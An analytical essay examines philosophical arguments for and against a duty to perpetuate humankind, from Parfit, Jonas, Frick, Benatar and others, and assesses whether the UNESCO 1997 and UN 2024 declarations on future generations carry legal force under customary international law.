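The non-identity problem makes it hard to identify anyone who could complain about our choices, even if there are people in the future. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, the philosopher Gheaus illustrates the problem with her own family. She flew from Romania to Germany to meet the man who became her son's father. If she had walked, to spare the environment, they would have met weeks later and probably had a different child. Her son therefore can't complain about the flight, because without it he probably would not exist.

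Large policies have the same effect on many more people. In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, Howarth (1992) imagines a society that gives up private cars and heats its homes to only 12.5°C to save oil. Couples come home at different times and in different moods than they otherwise would, so they conceive different children. If the society had burned the oil instead, the people born later into poverty would owe their existence to that decision. As long as their lives were worth living, it would be hard to show that the decision had made any of them worse off.

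Some legal theories address this by giving rights to future generations as groups, whoever their members turn out to be. That may help the farmers of 2150 under policy A, but under policy B there would be no group to hold the rights.

The procreation asymmetry combines two views that most people hold about having children. The first is that a couple who know that any child they conceive will have a short life of constant pain have a strong moral reason not to conceive one. The second is that a couple who would have a happy child but prefer not to have children do nothing wrong, and that the happiness the child would have had is no moral reason for them to change their minds.

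This view has an awkward consequence for humankind, though it seems harmless when applied to one couple. In any large population, some people will have lives not worth living. If those lives count against creating the population and the good lives don't count in favour, the balance is always negative, however few the bad lives. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the "absurd conclusion". Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, find the same difficulty in a related view, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

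Beard and Kaczmarek think the asymmetry partly reflects a different belief that people should be free to decide whether to become parents. This seems right, since someone could hold that nobody has to have children and still think that a world full of happy people is better than an empty one.

### Parfit on the value lost in extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

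Extinction also differs from other mass death in that no one outlives the dead. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them early and horribly. An explanation of why extinction is especially bad therefore has to say what is so important about the people who would outlive them.

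One answer appeals to the happiness of everyone who might live later. It assumes that a life worth living is good in itself, that the goodness of such lives adds up without limit, and that extinction prevents an enormous number of them. If so, policy B is far worse than A, even though nobody under B has a complaint.

Critics usually attack the second premise. If goodness simply adds up, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all have wonderful lives. Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion" and spent decades trying to avoid it. Owen Clifton raises a related objection in an abstract published by Queen's University. Postponing extinction seems to matter a lot if the future will be a utopia and much less if it will be a dystopia, but a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than the utopia.

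Parfit also described people who care little about the sum of happiness and value what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and moral progress. On their view, extinction would be terrible because the greatest achievements probably lie in later centuries. This argument doesn't require adding up happiness, but it would give people little reason to continue if they had already written the best music they ever would and settled every scientific question within their reach.

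Both versions yield an undirected duty, one owed to no one in particular, because the value matters whether or not its loss wrongs anyone. In a paper published after his death in 2017, Parfit suggested how the reason to continue humanity could come from future people themselves. He argued that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. A woman who is glad to be alive has benefited from existing, even though never existing would not have been worse for her.

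Beard and Kaczmarek use this idea to argue that people who fail to create someone can wrong that person by withholding a benefit. This would be a directed duty, owed to people who might have lived. The best objection, from the Canadian philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, is that almost everything we do prevents somebody's conception, so if possible people had such claims, everyday activities would wrong countless of them. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the benefits of existence may count for less than benefits to people who exist anyway.

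This reply reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because even very weak claims can be overwhelming together if trillions of possible people have them. It is also still odd to say that an act wrongs someone who never exists. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that their arguments could not force an opponent to change sides.

### Jonas and Frick on preserving humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas also argued for an undirected duty, but on different grounds. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he held that the first demand of ethics towards the future is that there be a humanity. He thought that this responsibility is to the idea of a human being, and that the idea requires real human beings to embody it. He did not derive the responsibility from the rights of future people, because he accepted that people who do not exist cannot claim anything.

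Jonas based his argument on purposes in nature. He held that a world containing beings with purposes is better than one without them, and that humans are the beings who can take responsibility for the rest. If nobody were left to be responsible, responsibility would disappear from the world. He concluded that each generation must preserve the capacity for responsibility and may never gamble with the existence of humankind as a whole. He thought it debatable whether an individual may commit suicide, but held that humankind has no right to do so.

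Jonas's argument is weakest where it moves from the existence of responsibility to a duty to perpetuate it. People who make promises must keep them, but it doesn't follow that there must always be people making promises. Jonas could answer that responsibility is valuable in itself, but then his argument depends on a value judgement that someone who prefers an empty, painless universe will not share. His conclusion is still the closest in philosophy to Article 3 of UNESCO's declaration. He wanted "genuine" human life to continue, and UNESCO's delegates wanted humankind to continue with its dignity and nature intact, though the resemblance does not prove that they had read him.

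Johann Frick published a less metaphysical version in 2017, in "On the Survival of Humanity". He argues that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a natural wonder. It has this value because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and a sense of history. The right response to something with final value is to protect it and help it survive. The value belongs to humanity as a whole, so Frick can accept the procreation asymmetry and still condemn extinction.

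He can also explain why preserving humanity doesn't mean having as many people as possible. Someone who values the Great Sphinx wants it to last but doesn't want a second one built. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones, so people who want to preserve humanity must create at least some new people. Her correction is useful but doesn't defeat the view, because replacing people who die is different from creating as many as possible.

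Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, presents a harder problem. He compares extinction with a series of futures, in all of which humanity continues indefinitely:

- If everyone would always be miserable, extinction is better.
- If every life would be barely worth living, continuing is better.
- If every life would fall just short of being worth living, he expects Frick to prefer extinction.

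The lives in that last future could be improved one at a time until every life is barely worth living. Someone who cares only about welfare would prefer survival once the good in people's lives outweighs the bad. If humanity's own value counts for anything, it should make survival better slightly before that point, when the bad still outweighs the good. Frick must then either accept that humanity's value can make up for a surplus of suffering or claim that it counts only when welfare is already positive, which looks arbitrary.

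Fanciullo concludes that we should reject such additional values altogether. That seems hasty, because people accept some suffering for the sake of other things they value, and it isn't obviously wrong to think humanity's survival could justify a very small net loss of welfare. Frick never claimed that survival had unlimited value, and he thinks the reason to preserve humanity can lapse if lives would be bad enough. He also thinks people should want humanity to flourish, not merely survive.

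### What living people lose

For Finneron-Burns, extinction is wrong because of what it means for people who exist. She follows the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, only individuals can object to a principle, and only because of what it means for them, so the value of art or civilisation to the universe is not a valid ground for objecting.

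*What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. Millions of possible people would never live, and reason and civilisation would vanish. People already alive might suffer or be killed, and some would be psychologically scarred.

On her account only pain, death and trauma count, because a person who is never born bears no burden. Extinction through pandemic, war or secret mass sterilisation would be wrong, but a painless end that everybody accepts would not be. Her view also does not easily explain why the deaths of the last eight billion people are worse than eight billion similar deaths spread over a longer period. The difference would have to lie in how living people feel about leaving no successors.

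The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks this difference is large. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they would live out their natural lives but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler predicted that much of what people do would seem pointless. A scientist might stop looking for a cancer cure that would take fifty years to find, because nobody would be left to use it.

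If he is right, living people have a strong interest in there being people after them, and anyone who ends humanity damages that interest. But many pleasures and friendships would keep their value without successors, and some people might not miss future generations at all. This reason not to end humanity also depends on how the living feel. A generation that sincerely didn't care about successors would lose much less by having none, and if all its members agreed to stop having children, it would be hard to say that any of them had wronged the others.

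According to Fanciullo, Scheffler also argues that people have reasons that don't depend on their attachments to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish. These reasons resemble Frick's and lead to an undirected duty.

### The chain of overlapping generations

Howarth avoids the non-identity problem by starting with children who already exist. Parents owe their children a fair share of resources, and the children will one day owe the same to theirs. He adds that it is wrong to put people in a position where they cannot meet their obligations to others. If parents use up too much, their children will have to deprive themselves or their own children, so the parents wrong the children they already have.

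He uses a society that lives on corn to show how far this goes. Let *S* be the stock of corn that a generation inherits, *c* the amount it eats and *n* the rate at which planted corn grows. The next generation then inherits (1 + *n*)(*S* − *c*), so the most that each generation can eat without reducing the stock is *nS*/(1 + *n*). With 100 sacks and growth of 25%, the adults can eat 20, plant 80 and leave 100.

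Suppose 5 sacks are just enough for a life worth living. If the first generation thought it owed equality only to its own children and bare subsistence to everyone later, it could eat about 46.7 sacks and leave enough for its children to do the same. All later generations would get 5 and, by the reasoning of the non-identity problem, could not complain. But once the first generation's children have children, they will owe them an equal share. They cannot then eat 46.7 sacks in good conscience, so the first generation should not have planned on it. Repeating the argument for each generation brings consumption down to 20 sacks for everybody.

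The model assumes that every generation has the same number of children. In a note, Howarth leaves for later work the case in which people choose how many children to have. Without this assumption, a generation can break the chain by having no children. It can then eat all 100 sacks of corn without depriving anyone. The argument therefore implies that people must not leave their children a ruined world, but not that those children must have successors.

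Gheaus's version comes closer to requiring that there be future people. She argues that adequate prospects in life include the possibility of raising children, for those who want to and would be good at it. To raise children justly, people must be able to offer them the same possibility, and so on without end. If adults knowingly leave a world that will become unfit for children in three generations, they force their own children into a tragic choice between giving up parenthood and passing the same choice on to their descendants.

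Gheaus needs only the claim that people should have the option of becoming parents, so the fact that many live well without children does not refute her argument. A more serious limit is that she does not think anybody must take that option. If every child grows up able to become a parent and freely declines, nobody has taken anything from them.

Her argument does make a voluntary end difficult to arrange. There are always children too young to agree to it, and some of them will probably want families. Today's adults therefore can't decide on policy B for everyone. They could stop having children themselves, but they would have to leave the next generation free to decide otherwise.

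### What people owe to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if humanity chose to end itself, even unanimously, it would wrong people who have already died. Many of them gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been.

Kaczmarek and Beard rely on a comparison with a liver transplant. A stranger named Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, who is dying, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard infer that those who benefit from a great sacrifice have a duty to make good use of it, and that humanity as a whole is in Jeff's position.

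Finneron-Burns's main objections in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) are that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice would involve, and that the argument assumes that bringing people into existence can benefit them. She also compares the case to giving neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will spend it on their children's education. If they renovate their kitchen instead, she argues, they have broken no agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust but may have an adequate excuse, since saving the money for their children would require a sacrifice from them too.

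On the second objection, they point out that people are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war. If the war had happened, many people now alive would never have been born, so preventing it did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. Their gratitude makes sense only if existence can still be good for them. This is a fair point, but some of the gratitude could be for the survival of their parents and grandparents, who were already alive.

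The comparison with Jeff has another weakness. Michael gave his liver so that Jeff could survive, whereas a soldier who died in 1944 may have wanted to protect his family or free his country, and he may have succeeded. Saying that he sacrificed himself for all generations to come requires a further argument. People have also made sacrifices for empires and religions that nobody has a duty to continue. The argument works best for those who deliberately worked for the distant future, and it gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice for the sake of the dead than the dead made.

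### The anti-natalist case for ending humanity

Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children, and some would regard policy B as the right choice. The best-known defence of anti-natalism is David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, because a person who is never born avoids every pain and misses nothing.

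Benatar would prefer humanity to die out through people having fewer and fewer children. He does not support killing people, since those who already exist normally have an interest in staying alive. He acknowledges that the last generation might suffer, with nobody left to grow food or look after the old, but a last generation will face this sooner or later anyway.

Benatar's position deserves more respect than it usually gets. He starts from something close to the procreation asymmetry, which most people accept, and follows it further than they would. Nobody consents to being born, and parents can't rule out that their child will be one of the unlucky. The 100 million people with just complaints under policy A would suffer real harm so that others could enjoy their lives.

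The best reply to Benatar is that he treats pain and pleasure differently without enough reason. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody benefits from it, the absence of pleasure should also count as bad when nobody is deprived by it. Most people also say they are glad to be alive. Benatar answers that people remember their lives as better than they were. That may be true, but it would have to be true of nearly everybody to show that nearly every life is bad. His argument is therefore not convincing as a general case for extinction, but it does show that someone who relies only on protecting future people from harm has no good answer to him.

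### Who owes what to whom

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views on extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, such as Finneron-Burns's contractualism, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On further-loss views, held by Parfit, Jonas and Frick, something more is lost. Pro-extinctionists, such as Benatar, welcome the outcome. A legal norm also needs an account of whom its breach would wrong, so the table sorts the arguments by who would be wronged.

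| Argument against extinction | To whom people owe the duty | Does it condemn a painless, voluntary end? |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness or achievements lost (Parfit) | Nobody in particular | Yes, if the future would have been good |
| Benefits withheld from possible people | People who might have lived | Yes, but the claims may be weak |
| There must be a humanity (Jonas) | Nobody in particular | Yes |
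| Final value of humanity (Frick) | Nobody in particular | Yes, unless lives would be very bad |
| Our own need for successors (Scheffler) | Living people | No, if they all agree |
| Harm to existing people (Finneron-Burns) | Living people | No |
| Chain of overlapping generations | Children now alive | No, if they stay free to have children |
| Sacrifices of the past | The dead who made them | Yes, unless the burden is too great |

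If everyone alive freely accepted human extinction, it would violate no duty to living people. Any duty against it would have to be owed to the dead, to people who will never exist, or to no one (an undirected duty). An undirected duty is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require a victim. But defending it requires agreement that human survival is valuable in itself, and people who disagree about that can't settle it by asking whom extinction would harm.

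Extinction is much easier to condemn when nobody chose it. If a company built a machine that killed everyone next year, every argument in the table would count against the killing, and Benatar would object too.

### The wording of the two declarations

Article 3 of the 1997 UNESCO Declaration says that people should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". It names no beneficiary, and the duty does not depend on anyone having a complaint. This fits Jonas and Frick best. It fits Parfit's adding up of happiness less well, because "maintenance" suggests keeping humankind going rather than making it as large as possible. The reference to human dignity also fits Frick's view that mere survival is not enough.

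Other articles have the same form as Carla's promise. Under Article 1, present generations should safeguard the needs and interests of future ones, and a government that chose policy B could claim that it had left none of those needs unmet. It could not claim to have followed Article 3, because a policy of ending humankind is the opposite of striving to perpetuate it, however peacefully the last people die. Article 3 is harder to apply if there is no such policy and people individually decide not to have children.

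The delegates also described each generation as inheriting the Earth for a time and passing it on, which fits the idea of a chain of generations. That description supports a duty to leave children a world in which they can have children. Neither declaration does much to support a duty to the dead, since both are about what people owe to later generations.

Almost everything that leaders promised in the UN's 2024 declaration is care for whoever comes later. For instance, they wanted to eliminate "the intergenerational transmission of poverty and hunger", which would also end if there were no next generation. No government would seriously read the promise that way, and the leaders also spoke of leaving "a better future for generations to come", which makes little sense if none come. This wording shows that they took future people for granted, but not that they promised to ensure there would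 be any.

The definition of future generations as those "who will inherit this planet" makes the problem worse. People who never exist will not inherit anything, so they fall outside the definition, and the text does not support an argument based on benefits withheld from possible people. Similar wording predates the negotiations. The 2022 elements paper, as quoted by Basson and colleagues, defined future generations as those that "are yet to come" and will "eventually" inherit the planet.

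In the declaration's statement that future generations "will inherit" the planet, "will" more naturally expresses an expectation than a commitment. If a woman leaves her house to "my grandchildren, who will inherit it when my children die", she assumes that there will be grandchildren, but her children have no duty to produce any. A supporter of the declaration could still treat the phrase as a commitment and argue that governments should not act to make their own statement false.

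Arguments about living people, especially the chain of generations, therefore fit the 2024 Declaration best. The leaders promised to consider children and young people in their decisions and recognised the role of families. A government that allowed a foreseeable catastrophe in 2100 would betray children alive now and the children they may want to have. These arguments cover most of the realistic ways humanity might end, but not policy B, as long as everyone alive is content with it and the young remain free to change their minds.

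## The legal force of UNESCO and General Assembly declarations

Neither UNESCO's General Conference nor the UN General Assembly can bind states simply by declaring something. So even if people have a duty to perpetuate humankind and Article 3 of the 1997 Declaration states it well, a government that ignored the article would face no legal consequences unless the duty had another source. The contents of some declarations have later become binding law, because states either wrote a treaty with similar contents or came to accept them as customary law.

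### What the founding treaties allow

Article IV(4) of UNESCO's Constitution sets follow-up duties for conventions, which need a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, and for recommendations, which need only a simple majority. It sets none for declarations, so the 1997 Declaration required less follow-up than UNESCO's recommendation on museums.

This is odd, because UN lawyers regard a declaration as the more solemn form. In a 1962 memorandum, the UN's Office of Legal Affairs explained that UN bodies reserve declarations for rare occasions, when they want to state principles of great and lasting importance. The office saw no strictly legal difference between a UN declaration and a UN recommendation. But it thought a declaration creates a "strong expectation" that states will comply, and may become binding by custom if states gradually meet that expectation.

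Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly's decisions bind members only on some internal matters, such as each state's share of the budget. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly enact rules of international law, subject to the Security Council's approval, but the other delegations rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 1. That vote makes it hard to argue that the Charter implicitly gives the Assembly legislative power.

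### When a resolution is evidence of custom

Customary law requires a general practice that states accept as law (*opinio juris*). A resolution can help to show what states accept as law, but it cannot replace the practice.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on a resolution in this way in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States over attacks on its ports and oil installations and the laying of mines in its waters. A US reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so the judges had to decide whether customary law also prohibited the use of force. They treated states' consent to the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations as part of the evidence that it did. They held that consent to such a text may show that states accept its rules as valid, though one should draw this conclusion "with all due caution". They also held that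 state practice must confirm the rule.

The International Court of Justice (1986) distinguished between legal and political claims. It noted that the United States had given political reasons for intervening in Nicaragua but had not claimed a new legal right to intervene in support of a foreign opposition. The Court then concluded that no such right exists. The distinction matters for future generations because politicians often say that we owe our grandchildren a future, which is a moral or political statement unless they add that the law requires it.

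In paragraph 70 of its 1996 opinion on whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, the Court said that assessing a resolution requires looking at its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states accept it as a legal norm. A series of resolutions may show this acceptance developing gradually.

The Assembly had condemned nuclear weapons for decades. In 1961 it declared their use a crime against mankind and civilisation, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions. The Court found that these resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a legal prohibition, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. It also noted a tension between the emerging acceptance of a ban and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". Those resolutions named nuclear weapons and called their use illegal, so two declarations that never mention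 AI are much weaker evidence of a legal rule about it.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, finished in 2018, turn these rulings into general guidance. Under conclusion 12, a resolution may be evidence of a customary rule or contribute to its development. The commentary rejects "instant custom" and recommends looking first at a resolution's exact wording, including terms the drafters avoided, and then at the negotiations, the degree of support, and the statements governments made around the time of adoption. A state that dissociates itself from a consensus may be showing that it does not accept the text as law. If practice is absent or inconsistent, a provision in a resolution is not evidence of custom.

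Some lawyers would give resolutions a larger role. One member of the International Law Commission argued in a debate that the Court had treated the 1970 declaration as customary law, not merely as evidence of it. Portugal wanted to delete the sentence stating that resolutions cannot create custom, because it thought the rest of the conclusion was sufficient. But even on the more generous view, the 1970 declaration is a poor model for the texts on future generations, because its full title includes the words "Principles of International Law" and it restates duties that states had already accepted in the Charter.

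### The wording and the conditions of adoption

The wording of the 1997 Declaration gives little support for reading it as a statement of law. Almost every article uses "should", and UNESCO's delegates described the text as behavioural guidelines resting on a moral obligation. The strongest evidence for a legal reading is the "must not" in Article 3, but the delegates did not suggest that international law already contained this prohibition. They mentioned human rights treaties in the preamble, which can support particular articles but do not make the whole text binding.

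The 2024 Declaration uses firmer verbs. The leaders who adopted it "will observe" its principles and "pledge" to carry out its commitments. A pledge concerns future conduct, but the Court and the Commission look for signs that states think a rule already exists. If the whole 2024 text became customary law, states would have to mitigate the risks of new technologies but would still have no explicit duty to perpetuate humankind.

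The two texts also differ in how many states backed them. When UNESCO adopted its declaration in November 1997, the United States was not a member. It had left at the end of 1984 and did not return until 2003. Its absence matters more than most states' would. In a 1969 continental shelf case, the Court held that practice must include the states "whose interests are specially affected" before a treaty provision can generate a new customary rule, and for a rule about AI those states would certainly include the United States. The Commission also gives less weight to resolutions from bodies with limited membership.

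The UN General Assembly adopted the 2024 Declaration without a vote and with nearly every state represented, but some governments denied that there had been a consensus. On the day of the summit, Russia and a few other states tried to amend the Pact for the Future, the resolution to which the declaration is annexed, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. An earlier resolution had required states to agree on the texts by consensus in advance. Two weeks later, Venezuela complained about an "artificial consensus", and Pakistan, speaking for 16 states including China and Russia, said that they had formally objected to parts of the text.

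Most of these complaints were about the Pact rather than the declaration. Russia cited the declaration as proof that consensus was possible at the UN. States therefore appear to have supported the declaration more widely than the rest of the package, although this may be because it required so little of them.

### What governments said about the 2024 Declaration

Speakers from 24 states and the European Union put their views on record at the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), held on 7 October. The statements most relevant to the declaration's legal force are below.

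| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The declaration is "not a legal document", cannot impose obligations or liability on anyone, and is not intended to |
| United States | The Pact and its annexes do not create or change any rights or obligations under international law |
| Iran | The summit's texts are voluntary and non-binding, and Iran is not committed to parts that conflict with its laws, priorities, or religious and cultural norms |
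| Argentina | Dissociates itself from the Pact and all its annexes |
| Hungary | Separates itself from the declaration's paragraph on migration |
| Austria | Joins the consensus, but its position on the UN's migration compact has not changed |
| Türkiye | Will interpret the declaration's commitments, particularly paragraph 27, in line with its constitution |
| Russia | Is ready to work on the basis of the declaration "in its entirety" |

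The British statement is the strongest evidence against legal force because it concerns this declaration specifically and allows no exceptions. The British delegate added that nothing in the declaration could make international law on state responsibility apply retrospectively. He did not explain why this worried his government, but the most likely reasons are claims over past emissions or colonial rule. The United States anticipated the argument that the texts merely record existing law, and said that the Pact does not accurately reflect that law "in all respects".

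Türkiye's reservation to paragraph 27 is hard to interpret because Türkiye may have been using the numbering of an earlier draft. In the published text, paragraph 27 is the action on preparing for global shocks, one of the few passages that could support a norm against AI replacement. Austria apparently used an earlier draft's numbering, since it objected to "paragraph 32, on migration", and paragraph 32 of the final text is about the UN's own institutions.

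None of the speakers said that the declaration stated a legal duty. Supporters spoke of commitments, ambitions and political signals. The governments that did not speak may have liked the declaration more than the British did, but their silence does not show that they accepted a legal rule. The text did not claim to contain one, so they had no reason to object.

Canada's delegate said that the Pact and its annexes "exist as a single complementary text", because Canada wanted the Pact's language on reproductive rights to cover future generations as well. This reading supports using the Pact's warning about existential risks to interpret the declaration.

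Nobody at the meeting objected to the idea of keeping humankind in existence, which leaves room for a customary rule to develop. International law exempts a state from a new customary rule if it objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. The British and American statements concerned the legal status of the texts, so they would hardly count as objections to a future rule on human survival. Both governments would probably object, though, if someone proposed a binding one.

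### Practice since adoption

States do some things that help humankind survive. In 2022, for example, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, to test a way of deflecting any that might threaten the Earth. Governments also run early-warning systems for epidemics and negotiate about nuclear weapons. A lawyer could present this as a general practice of protecting humankind.

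The second element of custom, a belief that the law requires the practice, is difficult to show. Governments search for asteroids because an impact would be terrible, and they do not say that they do it to comply with international law.

If a government stopped a dangerous AI project and announced that international law obliged it to protect humankind's existence, this would be both state practice and evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. For a customary rule to form, other governments would have to do the same, or at least demand it of each other in legal terms. Neither declaration has led governments to do this for human survival. UNESCO's perpetuation clause is therefore not customary law, and the 2024 Declaration has no such clause that could become customary law. A few more statements of support would not change this, because both the practice and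 the legal conviction are missing.

### Three declarations that states tried to turn into law

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most encouraging precedent for a declaration gaining legal force. The Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting commission, told the delegates that it was not a treaty and did not purport to state legal obligations. The British said something similar in 2024, but a text can still become law later even if states deny its legal force when they adopt it.

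States did a lot of work to bring that about. On the same day, the Assembly asked Roosevelt's commission to give priority to drafting a covenant, a treaty on the same subject. The Assembly adopted two covenants in 1966, and they entered into force in 1976. Meanwhile, many new states copied from the declaration in their constitutions. In 1980 the International Court of Justice referred to the declaration's fundamental principles when it condemned Iran for holding American diplomats hostage. Many lawyers now regard at least parts of the declaration as customary law.

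A declaration on outer space led to a binding treaty in less than four years. On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a "Declaration of Legal Principles" on the exploration and use of space. The United States and the Soviet Union were then the only countries able to launch satellites. The American delegate said that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet delegate said that his country would respect them if the United States did. States put most of the principles into a treaty that opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October.

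One of those principles would be valuable in a treaty on AI. It makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise what companies do there. Governments gave up little by accepting this in 1963, because private spaceflight barely existed. Governments that already have large AI companies would give up much more by accepting the same rule for AI.

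States failed to agree on a treaty banning human cloning, although practically no government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned child. France and Germany proposed a treaty against it in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which the United Kingdom and several other countries allowed. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years, and in 2004 states gave up on a treaty.

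On 8 March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The British delegate said the result would not change his country's policy on stem cell research. Under the test in the Nuclear Weapons opinion, a text with this much opposition is poor evidence of customary law, even on reproductive cloning, where states had agreed.

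In both successful cases, no state voted against the declaration, and a standing UN body went on to draft the treaty. The space principles also had the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, the states that could most easily have broken them. This was probably decisive, since a space treaty without them would have been almost worthless. An agreement on AI replacing humanity would similarly depend on the countries that build the most capable systems, however many other governments supported it.

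Article 3 combines an aim that almost everybody shares, keeping humankind in existence, with a prohibition on undermining "the nature and form of human life". The prohibition is likely to cause the same dispute over embryos and genes that arose in the cloning talks. A government that tried to turn the whole article into a treaty could easily lose the agreement on survival because of a dispute about enhancement, so it would do better to propose only the first half.

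The 2024 Declaration has one advantage over the cloning text: states adopted it without a vote. But no UN body is responsible for drafting a treaty from it, and the review planned for 2028 is much more limited than treaty drafting.

### Who has cited the 1997 Declaration

A declaration can also gain authority if states keep citing it in later texts. UNESCO's members have cited the 1997 Declaration several times, but mostly in a way that adds little. They listed it in the preambles of the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005, the Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change in 2017, and their recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Each time they cited the declaration as a whole, alongside many other instruments, and did not single out Article 3.

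Such a list shows that governments have not forgotten or repudiated the text, but not that they regard any particular article as law, especially since two of these three later texts are also declarations. UNESCO's members were also citing their own earlier work, which counts for less than a citation by an organisation with no stake in it.

In a 2013 report on solidarity between generations, then UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon included the 1997 Declaration in his survey of what states had already said on the subject. Courts have used it less, and none of the best-known judgments on future generations was decided on the basis of the Declaration, let alone its perpetuation clause.

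References to Article 3 itself are rare. Apart from the footnote in the commentary on the Maastricht Principles, the main one is António Guterres's 2023 proposal for a commitment to humanity's continued existence. This was the most serious attempt so far to put the perpetuation clause in a text that every UN member would adopt. The proposal failed, which makes it much harder to argue that support for Article 3 has been growing since 1997.

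### UNESCO, the General Assembly and the American withdrawal

The United States is about to leave UNESCO for the third time. Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported that the government informed the organisation on 22 July 2025 and that the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. Until then the country remains a full member. In its official statement, the government said that staying was not in the national interest, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said that she deeply regretted the decision, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

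The withdrawal does not change the legal status of the 1997 Declaration. Unlike a treaty, the declaration gave the United States no obligations that leaving could end, and the country had no vote on the text. The practical effects are more important. UNESCO loses a large contributor, and if its members wanted to strengthen the perpetuation clause, they would have to do so without the government that has jurisdiction over many of the leading AI companies. The absence may not last, since earlier administrations brought the United States back in 2003 and 2023.

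The American government has also become less willing to work through international bodies. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The country remains a member of the UN and keeps its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly is therefore now a better place than UNESCO to seek a commitment on human survival, even though UNESCO has already adopted wording on the subject.

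The Assembly's weakness is that governments disagree about what its consensus means. Pakistan, speaking for the 16 states in October 2024, said that the Pact's negotiating method should not set a precedent. The facilitators had presented successive drafts instead of letting governments negotiate line by line. Russia insisted that the summit's texts impose no obligations where states had formally objected. If a future text on AI passes in the same way, the states that dislike it will probably raise the same objections, and it will then be weak evidence of *opinio juris*.

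### What a non-binding text can still do

Supporters of soft law argue that a text can influence governments without binding them. The most direct legal use of such a text is to help interpret a treaty. Human rights treaties contain short, general phrases, and judges sometimes look at non-binding texts to decide what those phrases now mean. In 2008, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights drew partly on non-binding European texts when it held that freedom of association includes the right to bargain collectively. A lawyer could similarly cite Article 3 to argue that the right to life in a binding treaty requires governments to guard against human extinction. Only the treaty would bind governments, and the declaration would help to show what the treaty requires.

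Soft law can also create expectations that people use against their own governments. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from Europe and North America made promises about security and human rights but deliberately did not make the document a treaty. In 1976, Soviet dissidents founded a group to report on whether their government was keeping its promises, and similar groups followed in other countries. The Act did not protect the members, many of whom the authorities imprisoned, but it gave them a standard that their government had publicly accepted. At follow-up conferences, Western diplomats raised the violations that the groups had documented.

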